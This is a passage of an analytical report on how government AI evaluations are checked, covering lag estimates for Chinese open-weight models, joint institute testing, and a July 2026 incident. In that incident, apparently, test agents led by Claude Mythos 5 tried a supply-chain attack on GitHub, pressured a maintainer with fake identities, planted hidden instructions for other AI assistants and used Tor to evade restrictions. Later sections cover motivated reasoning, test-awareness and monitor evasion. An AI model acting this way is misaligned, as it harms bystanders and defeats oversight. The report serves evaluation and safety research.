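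CAISI's text can't establish motives, but its wording is weaker than The Decoder's headline. CAISI wrote that the US frontier "tends to lead the PRC frontier by roughly 8 months", which describes a steady lead. It has also published results that favour Chinese developers. It found V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable US model. For GLM-5.2's maths tests, it used a prompt from the developer, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

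A more practical objection is that outsiders can't inspect PortBench. CAISI answers that V4 Pro looks weaker on held-out tests than on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. *How far behind are open models*, an independent LessWrong analysis by a team that runs the private benchmark WeirdML, supports this. It compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. The open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

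The pattern doesn't prove that anyone trained on public tests. According to the WeirdML team, another possible cause is faults at the outside hosting companies that private testers often use to keep their questions secret. These faults can lower an open model's scores without being noticed. CAISI avoided this by running V4 Pro on its own cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommended. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to make sure the set-up worked. That was a sensible check, but GPQA-Diamond consists of multiple-choice questions, so it might not reveal a fault that only appears when a model uses tools over a long task, as in PortBench.

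CAISI could do more to make its private tests credible. NIST itself advises evaluators that they can share data on a representative subset of tasks and hold out the rest, or at least explain how they reviewed transcripts for cheating. In the V4 Pro report, CAISI disclosed its settings and token budgets but did not include sample tasks from PortBench or describe any search for cheating. It promised to describe PortBench in depth later.

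CAISI replies that it committed to the whole benchmark suite in advance and didn't select tests by their results. This rules out one kind of cherry-picking, although CAISI gave no dated record that would let a reader confirm the commitment. One of its charts includes only benchmarks on which V4 Pro trails the US models, as the caption states. The eight-month figure comes from the full suite, but a reader who looks only at that chart will underestimate V4 Pro.

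CAISI's equal weighting of five domains deserves more attention than it has had. Abstract reasoning gets a fifth of the total, and ARC-AGI-2 is its only test in the table. Cyber gets another fifth, and V4 Pro's score there is an estimate from a subset of tasks. PortBench is half of the software domain, so it gets a tenth. About half the total weight for the nine tests in the table therefore falls on two tests that are closed to outsiders and one that CAISI ran only in part. V4 Pro's large deficits against Opus 4.6 are all on these three tests.

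In its next report, in July 2026, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. But GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 Pro on seven of the eight benchmarks for which CAISI gave scores for both models. CAISI had also dropped abstract reasoning, the domain in which V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by the most. Some of the apparent catching-up between May and July may therefore come from the change of tests.

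A reader of the LessWrong analysis noticed another discrepancy, in the ARC-AGI-2 scores. CAISI reported 63% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5, but the official scores were about 69% and 85%. CAISI explains in a note that it averages over tasks, while the official method combines them differently. The discrepancy doesn't suggest bias towards US models, since CAISI gave them lower scores than the official ones. But comparing one model's CAISI score with another's official score could misstate the gap between them.

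CAISI wrote that V4 Pro "costs less than other models of similar capability", but it compared V4 Pro's cost with that of only one model, GPT-5.4 mini. It had excluded the other US models because they did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. CAISI defends the comparison by saying the two models are close in ability, and the gap between their scores, 749 and 800 points, is within the combined margin of error.

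V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks in the cost comparison, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. These figures count only tasks that both models solved. A buyer also pays for failed attempts, so the real difference could be larger or smaller. If counting only these tasks favours either side, it favours DeepSeek, because the result contradicts the September 2025 claim that DeepSeek's models cost more.

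### Other estimates of the gap

The best-known rival figure comes from Epoch AI. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reported that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2026 Epoch AI added a separate estimate for cyber skills, listed in its *Open-weight models*.

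AISI published its own estimate in July 2026, which NDTV describes in *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The estimate covers only cyber tasks, both single challenges and longer autonomous attacks (Stenlund, 2026, *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*). The programmer yaroslavvb used the Artificial Analysis index for another calculation, published with its code in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026).

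In the table's CAISI rows, the months for GLM-5.2 come from the release dates of the US models that CAISI named as equal to it.

| Estimate | Open-weight models | Tests | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four domains | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber only | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026, in NDTV | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber only | 4 to 7 |
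| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Best open models since January | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 on average |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Best open models | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Best open models | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber only | 6 to 7 |

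Differences between the models explain less of the spread in lag estimates than one might expect. Three groups measured GLM-5.2 within about five weeks of its release, and their estimates ranged from 3.4 months to about 6 or 7. On cyber tasks, though, CAISI's estimate of four months falls within AISI's range of four to seven, which is the closest any of CAISI's lag figures has come to being confirmed. AISI isn't a complete outsider, since the two institutes work together, as in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

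The choice of tests seems to matter most. The WeirdML team's estimate of the gap rises by about four months when the team switches from public to private benchmarks, which is as large as the whole difference between Epoch AI's estimate of four months and CAISI's of eight. CAISI's estimate, which gives heavy weight to held-out tests, is at the bottom of the team's range for private benchmarks. The comparison is rough because the team's private benchmarks also have flaws. For example, ARC-AGI-2 may have leaked to some closed developers, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

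Definitions account for more of the spread. In Epoch AI's table, Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scores 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, from August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, from November 2025). Under yaroslavvb's definition, which asks when a closed model had at least reached the open model's level, the match could be Gemini 3 Pro, giving a lag of five months. Counting GPT-5 as a match, because it is only 1.6 points lower and the margins of error are wider than that, gives a lag of eight months. Closed models improve in jumps, so a small difference in score can change the estimated lag by several months.

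The date of an estimate also matters, because the lag grows every day until the next strong open model appears. The estimates disagree on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. AISI's range fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months, while Epoch AI's average rose from three months in October 2025 to four. The WeirdML team found that the lag was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. AISI measured only cyber skills, where open models may have caught up faster than in other areas.

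In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cited Mozilla's September estimate of a three-to-six-month gap and argued that US limits on chip rental and tighter protection against copying could widen it to nine months. This is partly a forecast, and the article also notes that Artificial Analysis had recently changed its index, which slightly lowered the Chinese models' standing.

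All these figures give the age of the closed models that today's best open models can match. An official who wants to know when a dangerous capability will become freely downloadable needs to know instead how long open models will take to match today's best closed ones, which nobody can measure until a matching open model is released.

### What a re-run would take

Seven of the nine benchmarks in the V4 Pro report are public, so outsiders could start rerunning them immediately. Epoch AI already runs two of them or similar tests, GPQA Diamond and a set of mock AIME maths problems, with 16 runs for each model. But V4 Pro scores close to the US models on both, so confirming those results would do little to test the reported eight-month gap.

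CTF-Archive-Diamond would be a much better choice. It has the largest gap of the public tests, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on it from a subset of the 285 tasks, without stating how many the model attempted. The estimate may well be sound. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applied the same family of methods to 192 models and more than 5,000 questions, and found that 1–3% of the questions could be enough to predict a model's performance.

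A full run would not be expensive. CAISI set a budget of one million tokens, with a discount for text the model reads rather than writes. If that budget applies to each task, V4 Pro could use all of it on all 285 tasks for about $2,000 at the prices CAISI lists. An outsider who rented hardware to run the weights, as CAISI did, might pay more but would match the original set-up better.

The tests of US models are harder to repeat. For its July report, CAISI measured the cyber skills of GPT-5.5 and other US models using versions with some safeguards turned off, which the public can't get. An outsider who ran the same test on the public version of GPT-5.5 might record refusals as failures and find a smaller gap between it and V4 Pro. Developers also retire closed models, whereas the weights of V4 Pro will be as easy to test in five years as they are now.

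The security findings of September 2025 are also good candidates for replication. R1-0528 is an open-weight model, and CAISI used AgentDojo, a public framework, for its hijacking tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*. Repeating the tests with several jailbreaks would show whether the gap of 94% to 8% depended on the jailbreak CAISI chose. These findings probably don't apply to Chinese models in general, since none of the 31 public hijacking attacks CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 in 2026 worked.

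Nobody outside CAISI can currently reproduce the eight-month figure from CAISI's results. That would require a record of which tasks each of the 35 models solved, and CAISI has published only averages for a few of the models. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a science of AI evaluation needs this kind of task-level data. CAISI could release it for the public benchmarks without revealing anything about PortBench.

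Task-level data would also resolve small anomalies in CAISI's results. In its July table, Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro have the same scores and standard errors on two of the three maths tests (both scored 97.1% on one and 95.7% on the other). This could easily be coincidence, since the scores are so close to the maximum, but it could also be a copying mistake. In May, CAISI promised a fuller account of its method. Its July appendix explained the trend lines but included no task-level results, and a month later Congress was asking why CAISI's reports had stopped.

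## Tests that government institutes run together

Another government's institute may have the private tasks and special model versions that most outsiders lack. Several institutes have tested models jointly since 2024. How well joint testing serves as a check on any one institute depends on how the institutes divide the work.

### How a joint test works

The institutes mostly divide the work and publish a single report. The published accounts of the tests in the table below don't describe anything like the most informative design, in which two institutes would give the same tasks to the same model, keep their results from each other until both had finished, and publish the two sets side by side.

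The table draws on the July 2026 assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI, and on *International Joint Testing Exercise* by Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), which covers a two-part exercise from July 2025 on AI agents.

| | Kimi K3 | Agents: fraud and data leaks | Agents: cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | A public benchmark and AISI's cyber range | Mostly public benchmarks, which staff adapted | Two public benchmarks |
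| Who ran the models | Not stated for each institute | Singapore, with extra runs by France and Korea | UK, EU and Australia |
| Blind working | Not stated | Human scorers had the AI judges' verdicts on a separate sheet | Not stated |
| Results for each institute | No | By language, and each institute scored one to three languages | No |
| Analysis | One joint text | Singapore led | Six institutes split it |

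The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together and share research findings and model access. They published a joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and one of OpenAI's o1 in December. The o1 report has a section on British scoring, so readers can distinguish at least some of the British institute's work from the American institute's. The next joint test with the American institute in the British institute's list of posts is of Kimi K3, 19 months later.

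### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July. They tested only cyber skills, called the results preliminary, and said the way the model was hosted had limited them to a selection of tests.

The first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. Early stages include crashing the program, and the last is running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks as of June, scored 24.4%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading US models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 never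 reached the last stage, while the US models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The second test was AISI's 32-step range, The Last Ones. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten in earlier tests.

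These figures easily support the main finding that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading US models. Zero successes on 41 flaws is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 9%, far below the US average of 49%. The range result is weaker if one counts only completed attacks. Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as one success against six about 6% of the time, and one against seven about 2%.

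Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 is less certain. Its eight-point lead on ExploitBench amounts to about three of the 41 tasks. Kimi K3 also averaged six more steps on the range, but the institutes give no margin of error for either model's average.

Readers can't check the American side of the comparison because the institutes didn't name the US models, as Shen (2026) pointed out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The institutes also tested closed US models with safeguards turned off, which is a fair way to compare skill. But it leaves no US result to compare with their other finding, that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The assessment therefore doesn't establish how much more or less help with cyberattacks a member of the public could get from Kimi K3 than from a US model.

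The text mostly doesn't show which institute produced which figure, because it attributes every result to "UK AISI / CAISI". AISI may have run The Last Ones, which is its own range, while CAISI ran ExploitBench and made the charts. The charts credit CAISI and NIST, and the one showing capability over time uses the same method as CAISI's own reports. If this guess is right, each figure comes from only one institute, and neither repeated the other's measurements.

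A British rerun of CAISI's tests would have answered the suspicion that CAISI favours US models, so the lack of one is a missed opportunity. AISI is named on the report, but that answers the suspicion only if AISI checked CAISI's numbers, and the institutes don't state whether it did. They updated the page on 12 August without listing the changes.

Britain's AISI may still test Kimi K3 separately. It wrote in July that it would test the model on its own cyber tasks once the weights were public, but by late November none of its later post titles mentioned the model. Anyone with enough hardware could run ExploitBench, but not The Last Ones, on the published weights.

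### The 2025 exercise on AI agents

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are the institutes of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The network ran joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025, then a much larger one on AI agents, with results published in July 2025. Every member except the US is listed as a participant in that third exercise.

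The participants cared more about learning how to test agents than about how good any agent was. In the earlier exercises, they had found that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes", according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. They kept the models anonymous, so outsiders can't repeat the tests even though most of the tasks came from public sources.

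The strand on fraud and data leaks tested two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. Others paired an innocent request with a hijacking attack, as in CAISI's tests of DeepSeek. Depending on the language, the larger agent, Model A, behaved safely in about 33% to 57% of cases, and the smaller Model B in 14% to 35%.

Those figures come from human scorers. Two AI models also judged every run, and they disagreed with the humans in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. The AI judges were usually more lenient. For example, some of them passed agents that began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, which humans scored as a failure for partial compliance. Relying on the AI judges alone would have made the agents appear safer in most languages.

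The scoring rules also made weak agents look safe. When the user's request was innocent, both agents passed more often in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team concluded that the agents were worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi. It expects them to become less safe in that language as they get better at it.

The appendices differ even on Model A's English pass rate, which is 57.1% in the Canadian appendix and 60% in the French one. The first figure matches 89 passes out of 156 runs. If one team left out eight runs that nobody could classify, the same 89 passes would give 60%. This explanation is only a guess, but leaving out that few runs would be enough to change the rate by about three points.

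In the cyber strand, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, E and F, on two sets of hacking challenges, Cybench and Intercode. They started from a common set-up with ten attempts at each task and varied one setting at a time. Most changes had little effect on the scores. Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, for instance, produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for stronger models, and AISI reported in 2026 that larger budgets do raise the measured ability of newer ones.

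Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, mattered more. Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's results barely changed. Seah and colleagues suggest that the models differed because Model F's configuration excluded unlikely words, which limited the effect of a higher temperature, and Model E's did not.

The report's summary reverses this result, naming Model F as the one whose accuracy fell and Model E as the one that was largely unaffected. AISI's web page about the exercise repeats the mistake. The mistake is harmless, and anyone can find it by comparing the summary with the results, but none of the about 70 named contributors from nine institutes caught it before publication.

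### What agreement between institutes can establish

The most useful finding in the cyber strand was that some of the tests were broken. The analysts searched the records of the Intercode runs for signs of technical trouble, such as missing files or services that didn't respond, and found them in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The instructions for one task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts. Both models failed another task all ten times. The agent couldn't download a file from inside the test environment, although the file opened normally in a web browser.

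A second institute that ran this last task in the same environment would have got the same result, ten failures out of ten, because the fault was in the test.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much this limits a joint test. Suppose a team has a 10% chance of making a mistake when running a test, and the task itself has a separate 10% chance of being faulty. A single team's result then has a 19% chance of being wrong. If a second team runs the same task separately and gets the same answer, the chance falls to about 11%, because both teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. A third and fourth team could bring it close to 10% but no lower. The remaining risk comes from the task, so removing it requires a different task or someone who reads the transcripts.

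Institutes share code as well as tasks. The cyber strand used the British institute's software, Inspect, and a version of Cybench from the US institute, CAISI, even though the US took no part in the exercise. Sharing code saves work and makes scores comparable, but a bug in one institute's code can affect several institutes' results.

Separate tests can be better evidence than a joint one because readers can see whether the results agree. AISI and CAISI separately reached compatible estimates of GLM-5.2's lag in cyber, when either could have publicly contradicted the other. They tested Kimi K3 jointly, so they would have settled any disagreement before publication, and readers would never have heard of it.

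### What the network recommends

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, lists eight points of good practice that the network's members agree on. Members agreed that evaluators should report their methods in enough detail for others to replicate the results, include estimates of uncertainty, and check their results for problems, for example by reading transcripts. They did not agree on what to keep secret, which is the hardest question for anyone who wants to check a cyber test, and listed it among five open questions.

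In July the network finished its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026). It recommends using the same scoring rules for every model in a comparison. Evaluators may vary prompts and settings between models if they want to measure each model's best performance, as long as they record every change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The document also recommends checking automated graders against human judgement on a representative sample, a step that the disagreements in the agent exercise justify.

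The guidance is for outside evaluators and covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out agent testing, and so most of what matters in a test like The Last Ones. The network plans to cover agent testing next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The Canadian institute went further in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the government department ISED. It argues for openness by default and says evaluators should state the exact model and version, its settings, and any conflict of interest. AISI announced the guidance and linked to the Canadian post on 23 July, the same day it published the Kimi K3 assessment, which did not name the US models it included.

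### Are peer institutes good enough reviewers?

The first argument for review by peer institutes is secrecy. Someone who checks a test of hacking or weapons skills may need to see working attacks or dangerous chemistry, and few people outside government can be trusted with both. ISED proposes sharing such material only with vetted recipients who need it, such as the network's members. Peer institutes also have staff who do this work every day. A former State Department official who led the department's AI diplomacy wrote in Just Security that AISI is widely considered the most capable body of its kind.

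A partner can also make it harder to withhold a result. The same official saw CAISI test DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders couldn't decide what to do with them. The Kimi K3 assessment came out in a week. By mid-August, a member of Congress had quoted it in a letter to the department, and had also complained there that CAISI results were no longer being published (Khanna, 2026). But a partner who must approve a joint text can also delay it.

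One argument against using peer institutes as reviewers is that they have interests of their own. NIST wrote in February 2026 that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. AISI, which temporarily lost access to new American models in September 2026, would take a real risk by publishing a harsh review of CAISI. Institutes that expect to review each other also have a reason to be lenient.

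Institutes that run a joint test can't independently review their own report. AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3 together, so neither could serve as the outside check on that assessment, however careful they were. The Canadian institute could, if it received the transcripts and was free to publish its disagreements.

METR and Irregular do similar work from outside government, so peer institutes are not the only possible reviewers, although governments might still refuse them access to the most dangerous tasks. For those tasks, a peer institute that had no part in the original test may be the best reviewer available. Its review would be much more convincing if someone from outside government also read the less sensitive transcripts and confirmed that the institute had been allowed to publish what it found.

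## The July 2026 incident at the UK institute and the review it announced

In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing attacked people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI published an account a week after it noticed the attacks, and said it intended to have METR review the incident. In October, AISI and Anthropic, whose model had carried out most of the attacks, each published a detailed study. By late November, AISI had not listed a METR review among its publications.

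### From the first attack to the public report

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs, and gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July. Seventeen came from Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations, and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. It tried to get malicious code into an open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub and created fake identities to pressure the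 project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages to real people and planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants. Separately, an agent left public messages and accounts for agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

If each run used one model, nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went wrong (21%), compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%) and none of the 44 runs by the other five models. These rates are less reliable than they look because some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind, so the nine runs are not independent evidence about Mythos 5.

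On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff found the malicious code change, stopped the related evaluations and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They then searched all 122 runs with software and by hand, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there. AISI published its account on 4 August and said it had found no evidence of real-world harm.

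In its technical report, quoted by Willison, AISI called it "uncertain" how far the agent had understood what it was doing. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent concluded that GitHub was probably "genuinely real". The agent still went on to treat the developers as part of the exercise.

### AISI's account of its own errors

AISI attributed the incident both to the agent, which kept looking for a way to finish a hard task, and to AISI's own mistakes. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. AISI also hadn't told the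 agents to avoid manipulating people or misusing the internet, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

The list is candid, and outsiders could not have compiled most of it, but the last explanation is open to challenge. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, AISI published its study of cheating, in which some models had attacked systems that weren't the target. AISI therefore already had evidence that alignment training doesn't reliably keep a model within its task.

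The effect of the faulty prompt is hard to assess because AISI's post doesn't give the number of runs it affected. It would help to know how many runs had the faulty prompt, how many had a correct one, and how many of each went wrong. AISI says that some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt can't fully explain the misbehavior.

AISI also acknowledged that in several cases only people's vigilance had stopped the agents. These people included the maintainer and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment.

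### What AISI promised

AISI's post announced the review in one sentence. AISI wrote that it "intend[ed] to work with METR" to conduct an independent third-party review, and added that "we are still working through the scope of this review with them". It gave no date and didn't promise to publish the result. The phrase "work with" leaves it unclear whether METR would investigate alone or alongside AISI's staff.

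AISI said only that it intended to have the review and that it had already begun talking with METR. Some readers took this as a firmer promise than it was. Information Security Buzz, for example, reported that AISI had "committed" to the review.

The security commitments were more specific. AISI said it was building finer controls on internet access into its cyber ranges and introducing monitoring that could block an action as it happened. It also said it would add checks that a task can be solved in the intended way, and was searching past evaluations for similar behaviour. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the changes it had made "and the work that remains".

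### AISI's study of Mythos 5

AISI's study of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did came out on 23 October. The full paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), examined the transcript of the attack on the open-source project. A few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read the unredacted transcripts, and a larger group saw versions without the sensitive parts. The team also had the full written reasoning of every model it analysed.

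The first experiment replayed the attack from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. A long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, so software periodically replaces the record with a summary, and the agent continues from there. The researchers took the summary from that point and added up to 16 clarifications. One was that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, and another was that the attack would affect real people.

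In some runs, they then let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another AI system made up the responses to its actions, and nothing reached the real internet. In the others, they asked the model directly whether the attack would harm a real person or was out of scope.

Mythos 5's answers did not match its actions. With about four clarifications in the summary, it answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

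The explicit ban worked most of the time, though Järviniemi and colleagues emphasise that it sometimes failed. The exact 95% interval for the true rate of the banned behaviour is about 86% to 100% without the ban and 3% to 31% with it. The ban's effect matters for judging AISI as well as the model, because AISI had given its agents no such instruction in July. The ban might work differently in an ordinary prompt, or before an attack has begun.

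The replays also differ from the original run because the July summary described real people as "personas", which the researchers replaced with neutral terms in every replay. They also counted an attack as continuing if the model was only preparing a harmful action, so "continued in 25 of 25" doesn't mean that Mythos 5 completed 25 attacks.

Other models showed the same mismatch. Six of the seven that the researchers compared often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The result depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear only in Anthropic's Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

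### The case for "motivated reasoning"

The researchers think Mythos 5 reasoned towards whatever conclusion would let it carry on, which they call "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 arguments they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each model used them. The most common, which they report at 90%, relied on a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI agent, but many human programmers keep such a file.

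Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also made more of these arguments than the other models, including less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the errors.

The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it seems. Because the maintainer was real, any argument for that conclusion was right about it, and readers are less likely to notice flaws in such an argument. A better test would include scenarios in which the maintainer is part of the exercise, to see whether models then make errors in the other direction.

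The change over time is more convincing. Mythos 5 described the maintainer as simulated more often as it spent more turns on the attack. The researchers had another model check whether anything Mythos 5 had seen since the summary could justify the change. The second model judged that this new evidence pointed against any connection between the maintainer and the test in 18 of 25 runs, and it found evidence for a connection in only one.

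That other model was Opus 5, one of the models under test. It also classified the models' answers and simulated the outside world. An outsider could check its work by labelling a random sample of transcripts by hand. This would also show whether the experiment gives similar results when a different developer's model judges the answers.

### A hundred invented scenarios

The second experiment tested whether the July attack was a one-off. Researchers generated 100 simulated hacking challenges, each starting with a summary of failed attempts, and recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. AISI had used the same evaluation for its September report on GPT-6 Astra, which gave similar rates of such attempts for that model and GPT-5.6 Sol.

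| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
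| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The low rates should be read together with the last column. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but mostly because it ran into obstacles or expected to, so it might try if the attack were easier. Opus 4.8's rate is probably too low because it wrote so much that it reached the length limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

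GPT-6 Astra's figure is the hardest to interpret because, in 89% of its runs, it correctly stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the rules of the task, but they don't show what it would do if it thought the victims were real.

Järviniemi and colleagues list further limits. The scenarios are all cyber challenges, so the results may not apply to other kinds of tasks. Much of the analysis relies on what models write about themselves, which nobody can yet verify. The researchers suspect that training rewards models for finishing tasks even by drawing false conclusions, but they lacked the information about training needed to test this.

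Outsiders could repeat some of this. The paper includes the agents' instructions, the summary with sensitive details removed, and the opening texts of two scenarios. The researchers ran the scenarios on AISI's own version of Petri, an open-source testing tool. But they had the cyber classifiers switched off for every model, so someone using the public versions of the models might see fewer attacks for that reason alone.

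### Anthropic's analysis

Anthropic published its own analysis on the same day. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the company also replayed the July transcript from a fixed point. Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models under similar conditions.

This agrees with AISI's main finding that Mythos 5 was much more likely to attack than other models, though the figures measure different things. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported the results of an earlier Anthropic assessment of incidents in its own cyber evaluations, and those figures also measure something different.

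| Test | Starting point | What counts | Mythos 5 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's replays | Attack under way | Continuing it, including preparation | 25 of 25 with 16 clarifications | Most often continued, Opus 5.5 never did |
| AISI's 100 scenarios | Failed attempts at an invented task | Trying to deliver malicious code | 60% | 0% to 32% |
| Anthropic's replays, October | Fixed point in the July transcript | Starting the GitHub attack | 83% | 0% to 13% for three models |
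| Anthropic's simulations, September | Anthropic's own incidents | Severely harmful actions | About 80% | About 30% for Mythos 5.1 |

Models seem more likely to continue an attack than to start one. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 often continued the attack in AISI's replays, but tried to deliver malicious code in at most 1% of the invented scenarios. Some of that difference comes from AISI's broader definition of "continuing". Still, a reader who saw only Mythos 5.1's 0.3% rate in the invented scenarios would underestimate how likely it is to misbehave when it takes over a task that has already gone wrong.

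Anthropic also said its internal systems would have flagged the July behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. But AISI's paper mentions that, in one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company found that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Both statements can be true, since they concern different incidents and perhaps different monitors. A reviewer could check Anthropic's claim about the July incident by running its monitors on AISI's transcripts.

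### Why newer models attacked less

Both organisations found that Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5, but by very different amounts. The rate AISI measured fell from 60% to 0.3%, while the rate Anthropic measured fell from about 80% to about 30%. They used different scenarios and counted different actions, so neither result shows how much the model improved in general.

AISI does not attribute even the larger drop it measured to better alignment, because a model that suspects its behaviour is being tested may behave well for that reason. Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the evaluation was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time, also much less often than the newer models.

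In Anthropic's replays, the models behaved differently from the same starting point (83% versus 0–13%), but this doesn't establish whether the better ones were more careful or merely more suspicious.

Someone with the transcripts could narrow the question by looking only at runs in which the model voiced no suspicion that it was being tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newer model voiced suspicion in 240 of 300 runs and attacked in none of the other 60. Its true attack rate in unsuspicious runs would probably be below about 6%, compared with 60% for Mythos 5. That would be decent evidence of a real improvement, though a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

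### Questions that neither study answers

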